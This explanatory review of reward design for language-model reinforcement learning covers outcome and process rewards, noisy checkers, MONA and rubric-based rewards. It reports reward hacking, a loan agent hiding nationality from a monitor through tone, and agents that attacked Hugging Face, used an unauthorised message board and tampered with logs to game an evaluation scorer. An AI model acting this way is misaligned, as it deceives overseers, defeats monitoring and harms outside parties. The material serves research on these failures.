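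Kim and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of responses whose final answer matched the conclusion of their reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. If both figures cover the same responses, at least 18% of the correct answers contradicted the reasoning. Kim and colleagues also claim in their abstract that the arithmetic in the steps got worse, but their table shows a slight improvement, from 63.8% to 65.8%. When they rewarded correct steps as well, arithmetic accuracy rose to 90.5%, the share of final answers that matched the reasoning rose to 88.9%, and 76.3% of final answers were correct.

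In these experiments, unlike in PRIME, rewarding the reasoning hardly changed how often the final answer was right. It mainly helped people who read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

DeepSeek itself moved beyond rewarding only final answers for harder mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: a correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and a proof has no final number to compare with an answer key. The researchers trained a verifier to grade proofs as experts had, then used its grades to train a model that writes proofs. They found that a verifier could predict the right grade while inventing faults in the proof, so they added a check that the faults were real. Models that judge preferences have the same weakness when their reward depends only on the verdict.

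### Improvement from meaningless rewards

A rise in accuracy after final-answer training doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no useful information. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points when the reward went to correct answers, 24.1 points when it went to wrong answers, and 21.4 points when it was random.

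"Spurious Rewards" argues that training with meaningless rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math by amplifying a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often writes computer code while it reasons, although it cannot run the code, and it is more accurate when it does. This habit became much more common during training, even with random rewards. GRPO limits how far each update can change the probability of a token, and this limit can favour responses that were already likely. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the same useful habit, gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse.

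Many studies on both sides of this debate, including the CoT-Pass@K comparison, use Qwen models. That comparison has no control trained on random rewards, so it is hard to say how much of the improved reasoning came from rewarding correct answers in particular. This problem affects PRIME and the chess experiments less because they compare two informative rewards on the same starting model.

### Process reward models

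*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made an early comparison, on GSM8K, between training on final answers alone and training on the steps of a solution. Training on final answers led to about as many wrong answers as training on steps and needed much less labelling. But getting correct steps as well required either feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The best methods in the paper reduced wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7% compared with earlier work. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

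*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) compared training a reward model on each step of a solution with training it only on whether the final answer was correct, using difficult maths problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those labels. The model scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct, then chose the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the reward model trained only on final answers.

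These results made step scores look like a natural addition to final-answer rewards, but choosing among finished solutions is a less demanding test than training a policy against the scores. A process reward model is also a learned proxy, so a policy can exploit its errors. Combining the step scores can also make the reward depend on the number of steps, because multiplying them favours solutions with fewer steps (ten steps at 0.95 give only 0.60) and adding them favours solutions with more.

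Step labels can also be wrong. Human labelling is expensive, so later methods such as Math-Shepherd score each step by sampling several continuations from it and checking how often they reach the right answer. A wrong step can then get a high score if the model usually recovers from it. In effect, these methods apply outcome reward to intermediate steps.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, used the product of a process reward model's step scores as the whole reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 31.16% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 71.11% with ordinary final-answer rewards. On a set of hard problems, the step-score reward rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat, at 1.7%. The trained policy's average score was 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but 0.03 from another one, Math-Shepherd, so the policy had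 learned to score well with one particular reward model. The loss of accuracy was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter policy, which got 92.00% on GSM8K with step scores and 92.33% with final-answer rewards.

### Using step scores only where the answer gives no guidance

Despite this risk, step scores could help on problems that a policy almost never solves. If the policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, eight sampled responses will all be wrong 66% of the time. They then get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Agrawal and colleagues found that their 1.5-billion-parameter model produced no correct response to 45.6% of the prompts in one training set and 82.9% of those in a harder one. After one pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

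VeriGate uses step scores only when every response in a group is wrong. If some are right and others wrong, it applies ordinary GRPO. When all are wrong, each token's total is the score of its own step plus the scores of all later steps, so step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give totals of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8. VeriGate then subtracts the average total for the whole group and divides by the standard deviation. A trick that raised every total for a prompt by the same amount would therefore gain nothing.

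That protection is fairly narrow, because a policy could still benefit from a trick that raises the totals of only some responses. For example, if every step scores 0.8, the first step of a three-step solution has a total of 2.4 and the first step of a six-step solution has a total of 4.8, so splitting the same work into smaller steps may earn more credit.

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains over ordinary GRPO of about 20% and 12% for their two policies across six tests, or about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Most of the 12% comes from AIME 2024, where the larger model's accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%, which is one more correct answer out of 30 problems. Training with VeriGate did better than training on step scores alone in nearly every comparison, which is stronger evidence for the rule than VeriGate's small lead over GRPO.

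*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes PROGRS, a method that uses step scores on every problem but limits how much they can favour wrong answers. PROGRS combines the step scores into one score per response. It then subtracts the average score of the wrong responses in the group from each wrong response's score, while correct responses keep their full score. It multiplies the result by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary advantage.

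In one example from the paper, the task is to find the largest possible value of a fraction with four variables. The answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81, but one response assumed that all four variables were equal and got 0.75. Its steps looked orderly and received a combined score of 0.736. Subtracting the average for wrong responses, 0.643, leaves a bonus of only 0.093.

If two responses out of eight are correct and the weight is 1, a wrong response has an ordinary advantage of −0.58. Adding 0.736 would raise this to +0.16, so training would reinforce the wrong answer. Adding 0.093 would raise it only to −0.48.

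When the average covers only wrong responses, the subtraction changes the average update. Without it, giving all the wrong responses the same bonus would make wrong answers more likely. Preventing this is a better reason for the subtraction than the one Rezaei Ravari and colleagues give, which is that it reduces noise without changing the average update.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for the best policy trained only on final answers. Without the subtraction it reached 67.8%, so using the unadjusted step scores was worse than the best answer-only training. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS did best on three tests, including MATH-500, but one of the answer-only policies did better on the other three, with 66.0% against 57.0% on AMC 2023. The researchers compared methods by the number of sampled responses, which leaves out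 the compute needed to score the steps with a 7-billion-parameter model.

PROGRS also relies entirely on the step scores if every response is wrong. Both methods therefore use the learned proxy most on the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found that step scores matched correctness least well.

### When the answer checker makes mistakes

Even a simple check can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). False negatives often result from formatting. In PRIME's circle example, a rule-based checker rejected "4pi" because the answer key had "4π". Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite studies of both errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. In one study, more than 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. In another, language models used as checkers accepted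 between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

Their correction assumes that the checker accepts a wrong answer with a fixed probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with a fixed probability ρ₁. If *R̃* is the checker's reward of 0 or 1, the corrected reward is

$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. The corrected reward is then 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, for an accepted answer and −0.1/0.7, or −0.14, for a rejected one. Correct answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect checker would give, although any single reward may still be wrong.

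This version needs both error rates, and it magnifies noise when they are high. A second version needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by ρ₁ and the update for a rejected one by ρ₁ − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. The average multiplier is then 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training still favours correct answers.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 480 answers and rejects 520. If the model rechecks 52 of the rejected answers and overturns 12, about 120 of the 520 were probably correct. Assuming all 480 accepted answers are correct, the checker rejected about 120 of 600 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 20%.

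Applying the first correction directly to the rewards would have no effect in GRPO, because after normalisation, rewards of 1.29 and −0.14 give exactly the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the normalised advantages. They report that both corrections improved training on mathematics, and that the second was more stable when errors were frequent.

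Reward errors at fixed rates are fairly harmless in principle. In the example, the average uncorrected reward is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one. The gap is 0.7 instead of 1, so in plain policy-gradient training the average update is 30% smaller but in the same direction. The corrections presumably help because real training uses small groups and normalises their rewards.

Checker errors that depend on the text of the answer are much more dangerous, because a policy can learn to cause them. If a stock opening phrase raises the chance that a wrong answer passes from 10% to 60%, a policy that can't solve the problem can use it to gain an average of 0.5 in reward per attempt. A correction based on average error rates would give every accepted answer the same credit, whether or not it used the phrase. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains in such cases. The better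 remedy is a checker that the phrase doesn't affect, such as a program that reads only the final answer.

### When a correct answer is good evidence of sound work

In the notation of the theorem, the share of correct answers that come from sound reasoning is

$$\frac{p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta}$$

The share of correct answers reached through sound reasoning is high when unsound reasoning rarely produces a correct answer. A large range of possible answers therefore helps, as long as no shortcut leads to the right one.

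A correct final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems. Suppose only 1% of responses to a hard problem are sound, and these always reach the correct answer, while unsound responses reach it 1% of the time. About half of the correct answers then come from unsound reasoning. A correct answer is better evidence on problems that the policy already solves fairly often with sound reasoning. The policy is also likely to produce both right and wrong answers to those problems, which gives GRPO something to compare.

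The training problems should also vary enough for shortcuts to fail. For example, 2π*r* gives the area of a circle only when the radius is 2, so problems with other radii expose the error. The final answer should depend on every important step, so that one mistake usually makes it wrong. This is often true of a long calculation, but less true of a program with few tests, which may pass them all despite a serious fault in code that no test runs.

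Finally, the solver should need its written reasoning to reach the answer. The judges trained with TIPS learned to check steps only when they wrote out their reasoning, and the GSM8K results show that a solver's answer can fail to follow from what it has written. If a model can reach the answer without the text, a correct answer is little evidence that the text is sound, even if the answer is hard to guess and the checker never makes a mistake.

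## Whether rewarding results alone can produce the intended aims

A model can reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning or while pursuing an aim its developer never intended. An agent trained to make money through a computer might sell something useful or extort people. If the reward depends only on profit, training reinforces both. Good results therefore don't establish that a model has the aims its developer wanted.

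### The argument for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, argue that rewarding results becomes dangerous as AI systems grow more capable. They wrote the essay to explain the strategy of Ought, their research organisation. The argument has four main steps:

1. A reward for results depends only on the measured result, however the system achieved it.
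2. The measure covers only some of the system's effects, so it can't fully separate what is good from what seems good.
3. Training makes the system better at whatever raises the measure.
4. For a capable enough system, corrupting the sensors or institutions behind the measure will sometimes be easier than doing the task well.

They conclude that such systems will eventually game their evaluations, perhaps with catastrophic results.

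One alternative to rewarding results alone is to divide a task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard those with weak methods or unsuitable participants, and combine the rest. A person can check each step without already knowing the answer. This would also help with tasks such as 30-year forecasts, where waiting for the result is impractical.

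Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve its score on that measure. They also note that systems trained this way overtook more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. The later success of reasoning models trained on final answers fits this pattern. Since rewarding results does improve the measured results, the case against it has to rest on what the measure leaves out.

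### A correct reward that fits two aims

It isn't obvious how a reward that depends only on results affects a model's aims. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained language models with a reward that was always accurate. They turned GSM8K's school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A, so a model earned the same reward whether it solved the problem or simply chose A.

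They then tested the models on 135 questions with the options in random order. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and the model chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems after the same training. The reward was compatible with either aim, and the models differed in which one they learned.

Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. A language-model judge found this in 66% of responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, although a simpler check on the last number in the reasoning found it in only 19%. The training may have encouraged this, because in its early stages the models gave only a letter, or gave the letter before their reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help them choose.

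The habit also spread to other subjects. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A on 77% of 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 27% without the biased training. In one moral dilemma, the model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when the researchers moved that option to B. After 200 more training steps with the options shuffled, the model still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions in two of three runs.

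If a tendency to cheat spread, it could be much worse than a tendency to choose A. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) concerns this kind of spread. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the general explanation that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task. The survey reports that such a model may then conceal its intentions or pretend to be aligned, and that this behaviour can survive later safety training. The multiple-choice study supports only a mild version of the claim. Its shortcut spread and partly outlasted retraining, but in the dilemma the model showed a preference for a position on the page, not for harm.

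### Rules that fail to capture their purpose

Like rewards, laws and regulations set measurable conditions that only partly express what their authors wanted. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) used this resemblance in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* to study the effects that a measure leaves out. They built 72 simulated rule systems. They made 32 of these by taking real regulations and removing the amendments that had later closed loopholes.

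A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model read the rules and the scoring criteria, then wrote plans. Another language model simulated each plan's outcome, and reinforcement learning rewarded the plans with the best outcomes. The model was not told to look for loopholes, but whenever a plan exploited one, the system added a rule against it.

One simulation rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. The model's plan combined several fare loopholes with advice on avoiding the airline's penalties, and matched nine of the ten amendments that the researchers had removed. Across the 32 real regulations, the model's plans matched 61% of the amendments, and 91% of the plans matched at least one. Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first discoveries but had little effect on the total number of discoveries. When the researchers asked the model to review its own exploits, it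 recognised only 37% of them.

Training contributed less than these figures suggest. Sampling the same number of plans from the untrained model matched 54% of the amendments. On the 40 invented rule systems, reinforcement learning did no better than the best method that left the model unchanged. The real loopholes were also public, so the model may have already read about them. Banning each exploit also pushed it towards new ones. The study is good evidence that searching for high scores under imperfect rules finds loopholes, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is needed to find them.

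### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further to get a better score on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. They coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what an outside team learned about their behaviour. METR evaluates advanced AI systems, and its team included a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

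That researcher, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in a post of the same name. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR inferred that their motive was to find out how the scorer worked.

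This fits the prediction that capable systems will sometimes attack the measurement instead of doing the task. But the investigators had only six days on site, and they had to infer the motive largely from records of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. The incident also took place during an evaluation, so it doesn't establish which part of the agents' training led to it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigations to determine whether specific reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced the behaviour.

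### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a way to keep training from reinforcing harmful plans even when nobody can detect them. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action for its own reward plus the rewards it leads to:

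$$\max_{a_i}\; r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the situation at step *i*, *a*ᵢ is the action, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum and adds an overseer's approval:

$$\max_{a_i}\; r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The immediate reward is *r*ᴵ, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without checking what the action leads to, which rules out step scores derived from final answers, such as Math-Shepherd's. The agent still carries out the whole task, but training never credits an early action with a later reward.

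Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn a reward of 0.8 and lead to a program that earns 0.5, while trivial tests earn 0.7 and lead to a program that earns 1. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total reward is higher (1.7 against 1.3). MONA favours the thorough tests because it compares only the rewards for the first step, 0.8 and 0.7.

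In one of the paper's experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model assessed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made its decision using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers designed the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

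Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. The ordinary agent made nearly perfect decisions, which was impossible without using nationality, yet it received almost no penalty. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one, the agent began to present the same tight budget as a reason for caution. The MONA agent scored about 70%, close to the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

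The experiment shows that a reward for results can produce hidden reasoning, but it does not show that the monitor's penalty caused the ordinary agent to hide it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still encoded nationality secretly. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention it.

### What MONA gives up

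MONA's lower score on the loan decisions is what a developer would want, since the extra 30 points came from using nationality. But the same restriction can exclude good strategies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so MONA would have had trouble teaching it.

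Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and correct reward hacking. They saw MONA as preparation for systems that people can't reliably evaluate. They gave this advice about 18 months before the Hugging Face incident.

How much MONA reduces performance also depends on the quality of the approval. In another of the paper's environments, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole watched by a camera. It can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and exact approval, the agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

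Heath then replaced the exact approval with simple models trained to predict it. In the best run, the agent again never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails has little chance to cheat, so this result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and longer training could have made the agent either more competent or more prone to cheating.

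### When the overseer is wrong

Approval is a proxy for what the developer wants, and MONA doesn't stop an agent from exploiting it within a single step. For example, an agent can still learn to flatter its overseer. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote code that handled only the listed tests. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a single step is easier to judge than a long plan and usually does less damage. This helps only if developers keep the steps small enough, and a very capable agent might do serious harm in a step that looks short.

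A second blog post about the method, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, drew the objection that agents would learn actions that look good to a judge but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that the overseer's mistakes need not be so serious when the agent is fairly weak. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu page when the agent should be booking a table, the overseer can approve going back at the next step. He also suggested showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action. His reply is less reassuring when the agent understands the task better than its overseer does.

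Letting the overseer see how things turn out can bring back the original problem. Farquhar and colleagues based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions a frozen model made from them. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Approval based on foresight limits the agent to plans that make sense to the overseer. That limit disappears when approval depends on results, because successful plans are rewarded whether or not anyone understands them.

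Rewarding steps is better than rewarding results only where people can judge the steps better than the results. That may be true of a business plan whose effects will take years to appear. In mathematics, though, final answers are often easier to check than derivations. A commenter on Ought's essay made the related objection that people's limited time for supervision might be better used to specify results more carefully.

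MONA also removes only the incentive that training creates for multi-step cheating. A model may still plan towards other aims it acquired in earlier training, or a series of steps that each look sensible may end badly.

### Leaving the chain of thought ungraded

People may need to read a model's reasoning to detect bad intentions, which is a safety reason to leave that text ungraded even when supervising the process. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious behaviour. Training often penalises outputs that reveal an intention to misbehave, so a model can learn to keep such signs out of its answers. Its reasoning may still contain them if they haven't been penalised there.

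Suppose a grader lowers the reward whenever a model's reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the plan or by no longer writing about it. If cheating still raises the reward, the model gets more reward by cheating without writing about it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

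OpenAI discovered that automated graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning at the frontier scales of the time did not seem to make reasoning much less useful to monitors. These findings suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't immediately or inevitably make reasoning harder to monitor. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer deliberately graded reasoning for signs of bad intent, over a long period and with a more capable model.

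This caution is hard to reconcile with the evidence that rewarding a judge's reasons improves its verdicts, and that rewarding a chess model's claims keeps its moves consistent with its analysis. Part of the explanation is that a program can compare a claim about a chess position with the board, so a false claim earns no reward however good it looks. Nobody can check a stated motive that way, so rewarding reasoning for sounding honest may produce reasoning that isn't honest.

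A judge's list of reasons is part of its output, and a developer can grade it without grading the private reasoning that comes before it. A monitor could then compare the two and flag a warning if the explanation omits something important that appears in the private reasoning. This comparison is useful only if grading the explanation doesn't also change how the model reasons in private, which is hard to guarantee when the same parameters produce both.

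## Rewards built from written criteria

Developers can reward more than the final result without grading a model's private reasoning. They can write a rubric listing what a good response should contain and reward the model for meeting those criteria, even on questions with no answer key.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A patient weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the user asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The rubric gives a weight of 5 each to using the right formula for the full dose and recommending a first dose of about 150 milliequivalents. It gives a weight of 4 to explaining why the first dose should be only partial, and 2 to noting how severe the condition is.

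### From a list to a reward

Few rubrics written by doctors or other experts exist for training. Gunjal and colleagues instead had OpenAI models write about 40,000 rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. A model can copy mistakes into a rubric. For example, one science question in the set is about how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility, and its rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining what immulcifiers do.

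During training, a verifier marks each response against each criterion. The verifier is usually a language model that returns 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't, though a program can handle mechanical criteria, such as whether a text contains a certain word. A formula then combines the marks. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

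$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k* and *g*ₖ is its mark. A negative weight belongs to a fault, and a response earns that weight by avoiding the fault.

Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2 and −4. A response that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fault gets (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or about 0.79. A response that meets all three criteria but commits the fault gets 10/14, or about 0.71.

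In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) subtract the weights of any faults and divide by the positive weights only. The same two responses then get 7/10 and 6/10, and a bad enough response can score below zero. GRPO's advantages are the same under either formula, because all the responses in a group answer the same prompt and share a rubric. The two sets of scores therefore differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which the normalisation removes.

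The score replaces the final-answer reward in training. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a final-answer reward is a rubric with one criterion, that the answer matches the key. Developers can also use the scores to decide which of two responses is better and train on the resulting pairs with DPO. Instead of using the formula, they can show a judge the whole rubric and ask for one mark out of ten.

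### From general principles to prompt-specific rubrics

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, had a language model compare responses using written principles. These comparisons were used to train a reward model, so the principles affected the policy only indirectly. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) objected in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that a principle such as choosing the less harmful response leaves the model to decide what counts as harmful.

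Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had also found human labels unreliable where the instructions were vague. When users mentioned self-harm, some annotators preferred responses with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped people elsewhere. The team therefore split its safety policy into narrow statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's values". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response, and the total reward was

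$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here *R*_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and the φᵢ are the estimated probabilities for single statements and combinations of them. The researchers fitted the weights to model-written responses that they could rank from the policy itself. Even these narrow judgements needed a capable model, as average accuracy was 44% for the smallest grader and 94% for the largest.

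The method scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combined safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels. Its model was about as safe as the one trained on human labels and refused far fewer harmless requests. But a baseline trained only for helpfulness already scored 95.8, so the rules added little to the score. The comparison with human labels also doesn't isolate the effect of written rules, because a model grader replaced the human labellers at the same time.

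Rule-Based Rewards apply one set of rules to a whole class of requests, whereas newer methods use a different rubric for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of general criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) worked less well than prompt-specific rubrics because it left out the specific requirements of each question.

### Rubrics compared with a plain judge

Gunjal and colleagues tested different rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They evaluated it on 1,000 other prompts.

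| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The best rubric beat the plain judge by 12 points, but part of that gain came from information in the reference answers. The rubrics' advantage was 8.1 points when neither method used a reference answer and 4.2 points when both did. The same model did the grading in every case, so a better grader doesn't explain the difference. The rubrics could have contained some knowledge from the stronger model that wrote them, but that probably explains little of the gain, because the policy still reached 31.9% in a similar run with rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

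These comparisons are fairly clean, though HealthBench somewhat favours rubrics because it also grades by written criteria. The relative gain over the plain judge was up to 31% on HealthBench but at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The paper also claims that even the weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the judge with a reference answer, which is an overstatement because the method scored 32.0% and the judge 31.7%.

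In another set of runs, removing the labels that weighted criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the criteria about faults left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that those criteria didn't help because a model writing a rubric in advance cannot easily predict which mistakes a policy will make.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) created checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. They gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model responses of varying quality to each instruction and had it list the ways a response could fail. The same model then scored two responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy on each item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, they included its result in the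 average. They used the response with the higher weighted score as the preferred one for DPO.

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

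InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two columns give win rates on general requests. The most useful comparison is with the judge without a checklist, since the grader and the instructions are the same. This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the criteria, because the checklist method also used programs. Without the programs, the checklist method scored 73.8 on FollowBench, which suggests that the checklists account for most of the improvement there.

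In one example, the instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of words from several languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

However, the paper's title claims too much. The Skywork reward model produced better results than the checklists on both tests of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Skywork was more accurate than the checklists on RewardBench, yet training with it made the policy worse on FollowBench. Here again, accuracy on a benchmark did not predict how well a reward would train a policy.

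In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) report a larger gain. Their method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over GRPO with a fixed judge. The gain on the hardest HealthBench prompts was 2.5 to 3.2 points. For each criterion, their judge separately scores whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether there is evidence for it, and only the lowest score counts. The method also pairs each prompt with a version in which one fact is different, rewords unclear criteria, gives more weight to kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, and adds a reward based on whether another model can answer questions from the response. Because the method combines so many changes, the result is good evidence for the whole system but little evidence about the criteria alone.

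### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric can miss good and bad features that appear only as the policy changes. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that mentions only limewater turning milky. A response still gets full marks if it adds an irrelevant remark about acid, and it gets no extra credit for adding that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

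Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria at every training step. A language model compares eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns the important differences into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight of these to the human-written rubric. The researchers tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Reward | Held-out rubrics | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
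|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Plain judge | 58.8 | 51.0 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Model-written rubrics | 58.8 | 51.5 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 52.4 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
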